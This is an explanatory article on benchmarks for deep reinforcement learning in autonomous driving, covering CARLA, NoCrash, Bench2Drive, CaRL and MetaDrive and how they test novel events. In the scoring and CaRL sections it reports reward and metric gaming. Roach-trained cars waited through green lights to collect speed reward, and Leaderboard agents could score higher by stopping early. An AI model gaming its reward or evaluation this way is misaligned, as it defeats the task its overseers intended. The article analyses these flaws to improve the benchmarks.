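# Benchmarks for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving and How They Test Unexpected Events

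## What a driving benchmark measures and what counts as a novelty

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) trains a neural network to choose actions by rewarding it for their results. A driving agent trained this way learns to steer, accelerate and brake by trial and error, almost always in a simulator. A driving benchmark is a fixed set of routes, traffic situations and scoring rules for comparing such agents. Many benchmarks also test agents that learned by copying recorded drivers. Benchmarks can score ordinary driving skill fairly easily, but it is harder to measure how an agent will cope with something its training never contained, partly because it is not obvious what should count as new.

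### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the dark signals, some of them in the middle of the intersection. The company suspended its service that evening.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) pointed out that a dead traffic light ought to be routine for a self-driving car, and individually the lights mostly were. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. The trouble came from a precaution in which a car at a dark signal would sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it could proceed, and wait for a reply.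 That had worked in smaller outages, but this time the requests piled up, from about 5 p.m. according to a filing that Waymo (2026) made to California's utilities regulator, and cars stood at intersections until someone answered.

The filing lists 829 Waymo vehicles in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, not all of them at dark signals. In more than 96% of the stops, the car resumed driving by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing stops with cars, but it also records at least 63 manual retrievals and a 40-minute ambulance delay. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

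Waymo's cars are not pure deep RL agents. Engineers wrote the four-way-stop rule and built the link to human staff, so the blackout is not evidence of how a deep RL policy handles surprise. It does show that an event can be familiar to a single car but new to a fleet. Cars had met dark signals before, but nobody had met a third of a city's signals failing at once, with hundreds of cars relying on the same staff. In May 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), listed a recall of 3,791 Waymo systems that might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service there in November after cars got stuck on flooded streets, when flooding was already a known hazard.

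### How a deep RL agent learns to drive

At each step of the training loop, the agent receives an observation of the scene and picks an action. The simulator then moves the world forward by a fraction of a second and returns a new observation and a numerical reward. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and in deep RL it is a neural network. Training adjusts the network to maximize the expected sum of rewards r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

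The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Kiran, Sobh and colleagues, 2020) lists the observations, actions and rewards that are usually used. Observations may be raw camera images, a top-down map of the surroundings, or numbers for the position, heading and speed of the ego vehicle (the car that the agent controls) and of nearby obstacles. Actions are steering, throttle and brake. Rewards commonly combine progress towards the destination with penalties for collisions, leaving the lane or harsh braking, though the survey treats how to design a good reward as an open question.

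An agent trained in a simulator with pedestrians but no animals brakes for pedestrians because it was repeatedly penalized for hitting them. It was never rewarded for braking for a deer. Whether it brakes for one depends on what the network learned about pedestrians. It may have learned to brake for anything solid ahead, or only for upright figures near a kerb.

A reinforcement learning agent learns what is bad by doing it, so it has to crash, and it needs a very large number of trials. Because this is expensive and dangerous in a real car, most work uses simulators such as CARLA, an open simulator of city driving introduced in *CARLA* (2017). CARLA records collisions and other infractions in detail, and researchers can use those records both as a training signal and as a test score. Kiran and colleagues describe an exception, a full-sized car that trained first in simulation and then on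 the road, and learned to follow a lane for 250 metres.

Imitation learning uses no reward. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network learns to reproduce an expert's actions from recorded pairs of situation and action. Training never exposes it to the results of its own mistakes, and Kiran and colleagues note that such policies adapt poorly to unseen situations. A deep RL agent has practised recovering from its errors, but only in situations its simulator contained. A benchmark result for one kind of agent may therefore not hold for the other. Developers also combine the two methods, training first on demonstrations and then with rewards.

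### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test shows the agent a recorded drive and compares the path it would take with the path the driver took. Two common scores are the average displacement error, which is the mean distance between the two paths, and the final displacement error, which is the distance between their endpoints. The agent's choices don't change the recording. In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions control the car, so if the car drifts left, the agent sees the next moment from further left.

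Open-loop and closed-loop scores can disagree badly. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this to the structure of the tests. An open-loop score covers only the situations the expert got into, while a closed-loop score covers those that result from the agent's own driving. Open-loop scoring also tends to penalise sensible alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the other side, and usually leaves out other road users' reactions. Closed-loop results, however, depend on the simulator's physics and on chance. *CriticalScenes* (2026) adds that a path that looks reasonable compared with the recording may turn out differently when the agent has to replan repeatedly.

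Researchers are still studying how much this matters in practice. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier work that found no reliable correlation between displacement errors and closed-loop driving scores. Newer open-loop measures that account for collisions and staying on the road had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop scores. But that figure is based on eight methods, from a field where most planners learn by imitation. The paper also suggests that small deviations that grow into failures may explain part of what the open-loop measures miss.

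Closed-loop testing generally suits deep RL better than comparison with recorded driving. The agent trains in a closed loop and isn't trained to imitate a recorded driver, so its similarity to one is a poor measure of how well it drives.

### Success rate, infractions and the driving score

The simplest closed-loop measure is the success rate, the share of test routes that the agent completes under the benchmark's conditions. Some benchmarks require only that the agent arrive in time, while others also require it to drive without infractions, so two success rates are comparable only under the same rules. Another measure is the number of infractions per kilometre, usually counted by type.

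CARLA's public ranking of driving agents, the Leaderboard, combines both ideas in a driving score. In the classic version, set out in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, the score for a route is

driving score = R × P

where R is the percentage of the route completed and P is a penalty factor. P starts at 1, and every infraction multiplies it by a coefficient below 1. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* kept this form and added penalties for driving too slowly, for failing to yield to an emergency vehicle and for taking too long over a scenario, meaning a defined traffic situation such as a blocked lane. The current rules, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, replace the multiplication with P = 1/(1 + C), where C is the sum of the coefficients of all infractions committed.

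| Infraction | Classic coefficient (multiplies P) | Version 2.1 coefficient (adds to C) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Suppose an agent finishes its route but hits one car and runs one red light. The classic score is 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42. Under version 2.1, the same drive scores 100/(1 + 0.70 + 0.40), or about 47.6.

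CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 because, as it explained when announcing the new rules, entrants had found that they could score higher by stopping partway than by finishing. Under the classic formula, an agent that hits a car in every tenth of the route has a peak score of 7.2 after two tenths and only 0.6 at the finish, so it does best by stopping after two tenths. Under the new formula, the same agent has 8.3 after two tenths and 12.5 at the finish. Stopping early can still pay off in some cases. An agent that drove a perfect first half and stopped there would get 50, slightly more than the 47.6 above. CARLA advises against comparing scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1.

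The score can obscure an agent's response to unexpected events for two reasons. First, under the classic rules, an agent can score 50 either by driving half the route without an infraction or by finishing the route but hitting a pedestrian. Telling these cases apart requires the separate figures for route completion and infractions, which the Leaderboard also reports. Second, the overall score is a plain average over routes. If an agent scores 90 on each of nineteen ordinary routes and 40 on the one where a deer appears, its average is 87.5, only 2.5 points lower than without the deer route.

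### Four kinds of test

Benchmarks differ in what they change between training and testing. The differences are easiest to see with an agent that encountered pedestrians but no animals in training.

| Kind of test | What changes | What the agent meets |
|---|---|---|
| New samples | Only the random draw | Pedestrians crossing at other places and moments, in familiar towns |
| Held-out factor | A known factor, such as town or weather, takes a value absent from training | Pedestrians in a new town, or in fog |
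| Worst-case search | An algorithm adjusts the scenario until the agent fails | A pedestrian who steps out at the worst possible moment |
| Novelty | A kind of object, behaviour or rule appears that training lacked | A deer |

New samples are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same range of situations as the training data. An agent that does well on them has learned something more general than a list of memorised scenes. A held-out town or weather condition is out of distribution. It introduces a distribution shift, which is any difference between the situations in training and those in testing. The generalization gap is the difference between an agent's scores on familiar and unfamiliar situations. However, the benchmark's designers know in advance which factor will change, and a developer who dislikes the result can train on more towns.

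Worst-case search can produce dramatic failures without testing novelty. The pedestrian, the street and the car may all be familiar, with only the timing unlucky, and some of the collisions may be unavoidable for any driver. A novel event can also be hard for reasons other than its novelty. If a deer leaps out ten metres ahead of the car, even an agent trained on thousands of deer might hit it, so a low score mixes the effects of novelty and difficulty. Separating them requires a comparison with a familiar event of about the same difficulty, such as a pedestrian who runs out at the same place and speed.

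### Novel to whom?

Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, defines a novelty as "a sudden, unanticipatable, previously unseen change in an interactive environment" that turns the agent's training environment into a different one. The usual mathematical description of an environment consists of its possible states, the agent's possible actions, the rule by which one state leads to the next, and the reward. Standard RL assumes that the rule and the reward stay fixed, and a novelty suddenly breaks that assumption. The change may be as large as new physics or as small as one unknown object, so the deer counts as a novelty. Balloch acknowledges that the definition excludes gradual change, such as slow sensor drift.

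An event in a benchmark can be "unanticipatable" only for the agent, because whoever builds the benchmark must think of every event in it. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for agents that face changing worlds, defines something as novel for an agent if the agent has not experienced it or cannot derive it from what it knows. A deer is therefore novel for a policy that trained only with pedestrians, but not for one that trained with deer on the road.

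Whether an event is novel depends as much on what the agent perceives as on what it has experienced. An agent that works from camera images receives the deer as a shape it has never seen. A privileged planner, which takes exact positions from the simulator instead of sensor data, may receive only a box with a size and speed. The deer's appearance is then not novel to the planner, though its sudden leaps might be. Goel and colleagues also point out that a novelty can be irrelevant to the task. A deer grazing behind a fence is as new as one on the road, but the agent should drive on. Braking hard for it is also a failure, but would not be recorded in a count of collisions.

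Judging whether a test scenario is novel therefore requires knowing what the agent trained on. This may be hard to establish for entries to a public leaderboard, where teams choose their own training data.

### Robustness and adaptation

An agent can handle a novelty through robustness or adaptation. Robustness is how well the policy keeps performing without further learning. For example, a robust car brakes for the first deer it meets. Adaptation is recovery by learning after the change. A car that adapts handles the first few deer badly, but handles later ones well after its network updates.

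Robustness usually comes from varied training, which Balloch notes can be simple to arrange. But no simulator can include everything, and each animal that developers add to training can no longer be used to test for novelty. Adaptation does not require anyone to guess the change in advance, but the agent has to learn from encounters it is handling badly, which is a drawback on the road. It also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that trains on new data loses what it learned before. For example, an agent might learn to handle deer but become worse at handling pedestrians.

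Most deployed networks do not learn in use. Balloch's example is KataGo, a program for the board game Go, which lost 14 of 15 games to a strategy researchers had found against it and did not adapt. A benchmark that freezes the policy before the test can measure only robustness. Measuring adaptation requires letting training continue after the change and recording how far and how fast performance recovers. Waymo's cars improved after the blackout because engineers changed the system so that the company can mark a region as having lost power, which cuts the number of requests for confirmation. A benchmark for adaptation would test whether the policy can improve without such changes by engineers.

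## The CARLA benchmarks, from unseen towns to scripted hazards

CARLA is one of the most widely used simulators for closed-loop driving tests, and its first benchmark shaped what driving researchers mean by generalization. The simulator had two towns in 2017, and its developers trained agents in one and tested them in the other, partly in weather the agents had not seen in training. Later CARLA benchmarks added heavier traffic and then a published list of hazards. These later benchmarks are much harder, but an agent can practise most of what they contain before the test.

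### Two towns and six kinds of weather

In the *CARLA* experiment, agents trained in Town 1, which has 2.9 km of road. Town 2, which has 1.4 km of road and different buildings and textures, was used only for testing. The agents trained in four weather conditions, including clear sunset and daytime rain. Two others, cloudy daytime and soft rain at sunset, appeared only in tests.

The benchmark had four tasks. The destination was straight ahead in the first, one turn away in the second, and could be anywhere in town in the third. The fourth added moving cars and pedestrians. An agent succeeded if it arrived within the time that the best route would take at 10 km/h. It could ignore traffic lights and speed limits, and a collision did not end the attempt, so an agent could hit something and still succeed.

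The developers compared three agents, all of which worked from camera images and received instructions such as "turn left at the next intersection":

- The modular agent used one network to label the road and obstacles in the image, hand-written rules to plan a path, and a conventional controller to follow it.
- The imitation agent learned from about 14 hours of human driving.
- The RL agent learned with A3C, an algorithm in which several copies of the agent gather experience in parallel. Its reward rose with speed and progress towards the goal, and fell with collision damage and with straying onto the sidewalk or into the opposite lane. It trained for 10 million steps, or about 12 days of non-stop driving.

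The table gives success rates in percent, in the order training conditions / new town / new weather.

| Task | Modular | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 98 / 92 / 100 | 95 / 97 / 98 | 89 / 74 / 86 |
| One turn | 82 / 61 / 95 | 89 / 59 / 90 | 34 / 12 / 16 |
| Anywhere in town | 80 / 24 / 94 | 86 / 40 / 84 | 14 / 3 / 2 |
| Anywhere, with traffic | 77 / 24 / 89 | 83 / 38 / 82 | 7 / 2 / 2 |

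On the hardest task, the imitation agent's success rate fell by 45 percentage points in the new town, and the RL agent's fell by only 5. The smaller drop does not show that the RL agent generalized better, because it had failed 93% of the time in its training town and its success rate could fall by at most 7 points. A generalization gap is informative only when the agent performs competently in the town where it trained.

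New weather barely affected the modular and imitation agents. The paper attributes this to training that covered several kinds of weather but only one town, and it suggests that training in more varied places would probably help. The explanation doesn't fit the RL agent, whose success on the one-turn task fell by half in new weather.

### Why the RL agent did worst

The paper gives three reasons. Deep RL is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and researchers working on video games might try 50 combinations for each game, which was not feasible in a slow, realistic simulator. City driving is also harder than the games and mazes on which A3C had done well, because the agent has to handle a car's dynamics and a cluttered, moving scene. Finally, the RL agent trained without data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) or dropout (switching off random parts of the network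 during training). The imitation agent used both, and both tend to help a network handle images it has not seen. Their absence might explain the RL agent's trouble with weather.

To check whether 10 million steps were enough, the developers also trained a copy of the agent in a three-dimensional maze for the same number of steps. It scored 65 out of 100, compared with 60 in earlier work that had used 50 million steps. This shows that the algorithm was working, but it is little evidence of how much experience city driving requires. A later result with 300 million steps, described below, suggests that 10 million was far too few.

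The RL agent's one strength was avoiding pedestrians. On the hardest task in the training town, it drove 17.8 km per collision with a pedestrian, compared with 6.35 km for the imitation agent. The paper attributes this to the large penalty for such collisions. But the RL agent also hit another vehicle every 0.58 km. The paper interprets both learned agents' infractions as a sign that they handle rare events poorly, since an agent seldom needs to brake or swerve for a pedestrian during training.

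### NoCrash and the effect of traffic

Within two years, imitation agents had nearly solved the 2017 tasks. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) presented one, CILRS, in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. It succeeded in 92% of attempts at the hardest task in training conditions and 90% in the new town with new weather. They argued that the benchmark mostly measured lane keeping and right-angle turns, since it did not count a crash as a failure.

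NoCrash, which replaced the original CARLA benchmark, counts an attempt as a failure and ends it if the car hits anything with more than a set force, but not if it runs a red light. It keeps the same two towns and the same split of four training weathers and two test weathers. It adds three levels of traffic, and the driving model CILRS did much worse as traffic increased.

| Traffic | Training conditions | New town and new weather |
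|---|---|---|
| Empty | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

Moving to a new town and new weather lowered scores by 7 points on empty roads, while dense traffic lowered them by 55 points even in the same town. The main difficulty was therefore traffic, rather than the unfamiliar conditions the benchmark held out from training. This means that failures in the new town's dense traffic can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone.

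Codevilla and colleagues also observed, without giving figures, that their agents reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour had been more common in training. If so, even a car in an unusual colour is slightly new to a camera-based agent, and a benchmark that sorts objects only into "vehicle" and "pedestrian" would not capture this difference.

All five systems in the original NoCrash comparison learned from recorded data, so its results are not evidence about RL. Some of the agents would stop and never start again, a failure peculiar to imitation. They learned this from the recordings, in which a stopped car usually stays stopped in the next moment. Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem and found that it got worse with more training data. An RL agent with a reward for progress would gain nothing by standing still, but researchers later found that other rewards can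 teach it to do so.

### A different meaning of robustness

A comparison of RL algorithms in CARLA also varied the traffic, but by removing other cars instead of adding them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Policies*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) used six algorithms to train cars alongside other learning cars and a few controlled by the simulator. They then tested each car both in that traffic and alone. They used "robustness" to mean driving well in both settings.

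Training and testing used the same five places in one town: a straight road, a three-way junction, a four-way junction, a roundabout and a merge. Each car saw a small image from a front camera. After training, it drove 50 test episodes in each setting, and the researchers recorded the fraction of each episode that it spent colliding or off the road.

A3C, which had done so badly in 2017, performed best. Its car hit no other vehicles in four of the five places, and its off-road share never exceeded 0.3 in traffic or 0.1 alone. Sharif and Marijan also rated TD3 highly. It outputs continuous steering and speed commands, whereas A3C in this study chose from nine fixed actions. PPO, IMPALA and DDPG did poorly, and DQN drove well mainly when it was alone.

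Most of the cars did better on an empty road. On the straight road, PPO's share of time in collision with objects fell from 0.76 to 0.2 when the other cars were removed. TD3 did worse alone at the roundabout, where its collision share rose from 0 to 0.59 and its off-road share from 0.1 to 0.55. It may have learned to use other cars as a guide around the curve, though the experiment can't confirm this. Removing something familiar can therefore disturb a policy as much as adding something unfamiliar.

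The ranking is weak evidence about the algorithms. Each car trained for only 1.2 to 1.6 million steps, and PPO, which performed poorly in this test, produced the strongest RL planner of 2025 in CARLA when researchers gave it more experience, a better reward and cleaner observations. The roads also stayed the same throughout and no new kind of object or behaviour appeared, so a car could be robust in this sense without ever having encountered anything novel.

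### Leaderboard 2.0 and its list of hazards

CARLA's public Leaderboard shifted the emphasis from unseen towns to traffic situations. It bases its scenarios on a typology from the regulator NHTSA. The full published list includes merging, yielding to emergency vehicles and coping with cyclists. Version 2.0 has 39 scenario types, which a script triggers when the agent reaches certain points on its route.

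The official test routes are 7 to 10 km long and full of these scenarios. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, reported that every entrant at the time scored below 10 out of 100. Because penalties are multiplied together, a few mistakes over several kilometres reduced the score to almost zero, which made it hard to tell a moderately good agent from a bad one.

Bench2Drive has 220 short routes of about 150 metres, each with a single scenario. The routes cover 44 scenario types, 39 from the Leaderboard and five new ones, and each type has five routes in different places and weather. In one type, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. In another, the ego vehicle loses control on a bad road surface and has to recover its lane. The benchmark reports the driving score and a success rate, which counts only routes where the agent reaches the destination in time without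 any infraction. It also groups the scenarios into five skills: merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs.

It also comes with official training data, so that researchers can compare learning methods on the same data. The full set contains 10,000 clips, and most entrants use a subset of 1,000. The clips cover the same 44 scenario types as the test, in 12 towns and 23 kinds of weather, and Jia and colleagues balanced them so that no type would be rare. An entrant has therefore seen examples of every hazard before the test begins.

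The driver in those clips is Think2Drive, an RL agent that learned by trial and error with exact information from the simulator, practising partly inside a learned model of how traffic develops. Jia and colleagues ran it on set routes and kept only the drives without infractions. Many of the imitation agents on Bench2Drive have therefore learned to copy a deep RL policy.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* notes that researchers use two scoring protocols. One counts driving too slowly as an infraction, and the other reports it separately and allows more time. Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the first and 73.86 under the second. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found a worse problem in the benchmark's separate comfort measure. Across eight models, that measure had a correlation of 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still. They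 also found that the test software can replace a model's own steering with an angle towards the next route point, and that it can supply route points quite unlike those the model had in training. The second flaw is an accidental distribution shift that could lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to traffic hazards.

### CaRL and a simpler reward

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest demonstration of what deep RL can do in CARLA. It trains a privileged planner with PPO, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The planner's input is a top-down map showing roads, vehicles and other objects.

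Most earlier RL planners added up several rewards, for example for keeping a suitable speed, position and heading. A hand-written planner set these targets, so its mistakes became part of the reward. The agent could also find loopholes. Roach, a popular earlier RL planner, rewards a car for having the right speed, which is zero at a red light. Jaeger and colleagues found that some cars learned to sit through the short green phase and wait for the next red light, because they collected so much reward by standing there.

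CaRL's reward at each step is

rₜ = RCₜ × ∏pₜ − T

where RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car covers in that step. Each pₜ is a factor between 0 and 1 that lowers the reward while the car breaks a softer rule, such as the speed limit. T is a final penalty of 1 for a collision or for running a red light, and 0 otherwise. Any major infraction also ends the episode.

Suppose a car drives the first half of its route perfectly and then hits another vehicle. Ignoring the discounting of later rewards, it has earned 50 points and loses 1, for a total of 49. The larger loss is the other 50 points, which it can no longer earn. A route offers only 100 points, so the car can't earn extra by waiting at lights, and driving that earns all 100 also earns a perfect driving score.

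This reward gives the agent less guidance than Roach's does, and it worked worse with ordinary settings. The result reversed when Jaeger and colleagues increased the mini-batch, the number of recorded steps used in each update, from 256 to 1,024. The driving score rose from 21 to 38 with the simple reward but fell from 34 to 2 with Roach's, as the cars learned to stay still on many routes. Large batches let many simulators run in parallel, so the team could then increase training from 10 million steps of experience to 300 million. The longer training took a week on one server with eight graphics processors and raised the score from 31 to 64.

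These scores come from longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes, each 1 to 2 km long, with seven of the Leaderboard's scenario types. Jaeger and colleagues compared five privileged planners on it.

| Planner | Method | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 |
| CaRL | RL (PPO) | 64 |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 |
| Roach | RL (PPO) | 22 |
| Think2Drive | RL with a learned world model | 7 |

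The team rebuilt Roach and Think2Drive from their published descriptions. Think2Drive's score of 7 is surprisingly low for an agent that drove well enough to supply Bench2Drive's training data, so the table may understate its ability. The lead over Roach is more convincing because the experiments on reward and scale show what causes it.

PDM-Lite won partly because it had information that no car on a real road could have. It reads the upcoming scenario and its parameters from the benchmark, then applies a rule written for that scenario. It would lose this advantage in an event that nobody had written a rule for. Jaeger and colleagues similarly call the approach unrealistic for the long tail of rare situations. CaRL has no such rules, but their experiments do not test whether it would handle such an event better.

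The method also worked in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded real drives. CaRL scored 91.3 out of 100 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to it according to the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following the car ahead. The best pure imitation planner in the comparison dropped from 89.6 to 82.7 when the other cars reacted. A rule-based planner again came first, scoring above 92 in both settings.

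### Who leads now

The best agents on Bench2Drive are not trained by RL. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, October 2026) lists TFv6 at the top, with a driving score of 94.70 and a success rate of 82.1%. TFv6, from *LEAD* (2025), uses cameras and lidar and was trained to imitate a version of PDM-Lite. The table compares it with other strong agents and two that used RL.

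| Agent | Training | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFv6 | Imitation of a rule-based planner | 94.70 | 82.1% |
| SparseDriveV2 | Imitation of Think2Drive | 89.15 | 70.0% |
| AlignDrive | Imitation of Think2Drive | 89.07 | 73.2% |
| CLEAR | Imitation, then RL (PPO) | 86.8 | 69.5% |
| Raw2Drive | RL with learned world models | 71.4 | 50.2% |

*CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures for the last two. The public *Bench2Drive* ranking gives Raw2Drive 74.36 instead, and lists R2SE, another agent with an RL stage, at 86.28. MindDrive, which learned by imitation and then by RL on 44 routes in CARLA, scores 78.04 in the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026). Small differences between these scores mean little, but all of them are far from TFv6's.

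Imitation may lead partly because its teachers are good. PDM-Lite itself scores 97.02 on Bench2Drive, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), so a student that copies it closely will do very well. PDM-Lite is also consistent. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran PDM-Lite and Think2Drive three times each through a scenario that requires hard braking. PDM-Lite's speed was identical every time, while Think2Drive's varied by about 3 metres per second on average. Different speeds in nearly identical scenes make it harder for a network to learn which speed is right. The same researchers' method of learning speed from safety criteria, instead of copying it, added about 30 points to the scores of two older models that had learned from Think2Drive, but lowered TFv6's score by 2.4 points.

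CLEAR shows most clearly what RL adds to a camera-based agent. Shi and colleagues first used imitation to train a vision-language-action model, which combines image and language processing with driving commands. They then froze most of the model and used PPO to learn corrections to its planned path and speed, with a reward much like CaRL's. This stage took about six days and 100 million steps in 64 parallel simulators.

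On longest6 v2, the imitation model SimLingo scored 13.11 and finished none of the routes successfully, while the version of CLEAR with the same underlying language model scored 37.44 and succeeded on 25% of them. On Bench2Drive, the two scored 85.1 and 85.9. Small errors have time to grow on routes of a kilometre or more, so an agent that has practised dealing with the results of its own errors should benefit most there. But the RL stage also used CaRL's training routes, which were built around the scenario types of longest6 v2, so some of the gain may come from practising for that test.

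The results by skill are mixed too. The matching version of CLEAR scored higher than SimLingo at giving way (69.0% against 53.3%), a skill that covers just two scenario types. It scored lower on traffic signs (67.9% against 82.5%) and emergency braking (83.4% against 88.3%). RL therefore did not improve emergency braking, the skill closest to reacting to a sudden event.

Among privileged planners, imitation has also caught up with RL. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports that its planner outperformed both CaRL and PDM-Lite on longest6 v2. A newer RL planner, *PlanRL* (2026), beat CaRL on NoCrash and the first version of the Leaderboard. However, it was compared with CaRL's released network, which had been trained with a different car and a different version of CARLA. The comparison therefore also tested how CaRL copes with an unfamiliar vehicle, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due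 to PlanRL's design.

### Familiar hazards in new places

In one respect, the recent benchmarks are less demanding than the 2017 experiment, which kept its test town out of training. Bench2Drive's agents train in the towns where they are tested. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning* therefore calls it a "training" benchmark, closer to a robotaxi service in a mapped area than to a test in unseen towns. Jaeger and colleagues describe longest6 v2 and the nuPlan test set the same way, and acknowledge that they have not tried CaRL in new towns. CaRL also trained on all seven scenario types in its CARLA test.

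These are mainly tests on new samples. The exact route, the moment when a pedestrian steps out and the combination of weather and traffic may be new to the agent, but it has practised this kind of hazard. A high score is still a substantial achievement. In 2017, the RL agent could rarely cross its own training town. CaRL now drives routes of over a kilometre through fast traffic and repeated hazards, though it is given perfect information about its surroundings.

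An agent could score high on Bench2Drive by learning to avoid obstacles in general or by learning only a response to each of the benchmark's 44 situations. Distinguishing the two requires testing on other events, such as those on the 100 rare routes that *BLUE* (2026) describes in a newer benchmark, Fail2Drive. The policies in these experiments also stopped learning once testing began, so the results provide no evidence about adaptation.

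## Unseen roads and traffic in MetaDrive, Driver Dojo and TorchDriveEnv

CARLA has only about ten towns, each built by hand. An agent that trains in them can do well by memorising particular bends and junctions, and a test on the same streets will not reveal this. MetaDrive (2021) and Driver Dojo (2022) address the problem by generating thousands of new roads. TorchDriveEnv (2024) addresses it by filling CARLA's maps with simulated drivers who start in different places each time and react to the agent.

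The method comes from video games. OpenAI's *The generalization challenge* describes nine agents that learned CoinRun, a game whose levels a program generates. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth never saw the same level twice. The generalization gap shows how much an agent has memorised. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* reports that in randomly generated mazes, a sizeable gap remained even with 20,000 training levels.

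### How MetaDrive builds its maps

MetaDrive grew out of PGDrive, a simulator that Li, Peng and colleagues introduced in *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (2020). In procedural generation, an algorithm creates content from random numbers. PGDrive's algorithm joins road blocks of seven types: straight, curve, ramp, fork, roundabout, T-intersection and four-way intersection. Each block has adjustable parameters, such as curvature or number of lanes, and at least one "socket", usually a straight piece of road, where another block can connect. A T-intersection has three sockets and a roundabout has four.

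The algorithm builds a map as follows:

1. It picks a block type at random, with equal chances for each, and draws random values for the block's parameters.
2. It picks one socket on the new block and one on the existing road network, and rotates the new block so that the two line up.
3. It checks whether the new block would cross any existing road. If not, it attaches the block.
4. If the roads would cross, it discards the block and tries another. After a set number of failures, it removes the last block it attached and continues from there.
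5. It stops when the map has the required number of blocks.

For example, if the algorithm attaches a roundabout to a straight road and then draws a curve that would cross that road, it discards the curve and draws another block.

The simulator then adds D × L × X/10 cars, where D is traffic density, L is the total road length in metres and X is the average number of lanes. At the default density of 0.1, 300 metres of three-lane road gets nine cars. The cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, with a separate rule for changing lanes, and each has its own target speed and destination.

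*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) trades realistic images for speed. The simulator runs at up to 300 steps per second on an ordinary PC, compared with about 25 for CARLA in the PGDrive study. This speed makes it practical to train on many maps.

### Separating training maps from test maps

Every map depends on a random seed, a number that fixes all the generator's random choices. The same seed always produces the same scene, so researchers can keep training and test maps separate by using different seeds. In an example from *Environments*, a page of MetaDrive's documentation, the agent trains on seeds 1000 to 1999 and is tested on seeds 0 to 199.

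This guarantees that no test map is a copy of a training map, but test maps can still be very similar to training maps. The main experiments used maps of three blocks. With seven types of block, there are at most 7³ = 343 sequences of types, and 1,000 training maps will contain most of them. A typical test map will therefore repeat a sequence from training, such as a curve followed by a roundabout and a ramp, but with different measurements and traffic.

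### What more training maps achieved

Li and colleagues trained agents on seven sets of scenes, ranging from one scene to 1,000, and tested them all on the same unseen scenes. They used PPO and SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), which stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. PPO trained for up to 10 million steps and SAC for up to 1 million, or about 28 hours of driving. The agents received 240 lidar-like distance readings, the positions and headings of the four nearest vehicles, and points marking the route, rather than camera images. They earned rewards for progress and speed, plus 20 points for arriving, and lost 10 points for a crash and 5 for leaving the road.

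Agents trained on a single map learned to drive it but did much worse on the test maps. With more training maps, test success rose, and the rates of crashing and leaving the road fell sharply. With the larger sets, test performance could match training performance. SAC generalized better than PPO and gave steadier results. Li and colleagues published these results as curves averaged over five runs, without exact values. They also note that performance on the training maps fell as the sets grew. The gap between training and test performance therefore closed partly because of this decline and partly because test success rose.

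Exact figures for the two algorithms come from a harder task, with traffic cones and broken-down vehicles scattered on the road. A collision added 1 to a running cost but did not end the drive. Li and colleagues compared two ways of discouraging collisions. One subtracts the cost from the reward. The other, the Lagrangian method, solves

max over θ, min over λ ≥ 0 of E[R − λ(C − d)]

where θ is the policy's parameters, R is the total reward for a drive, C is its total cost and d is the acceptable cost. The weight λ rises while the average cost is above d and falls when it is below, so the penalty adjusts itself during training. The comparison also included CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization), which builds the cost limit into each update of the policy.

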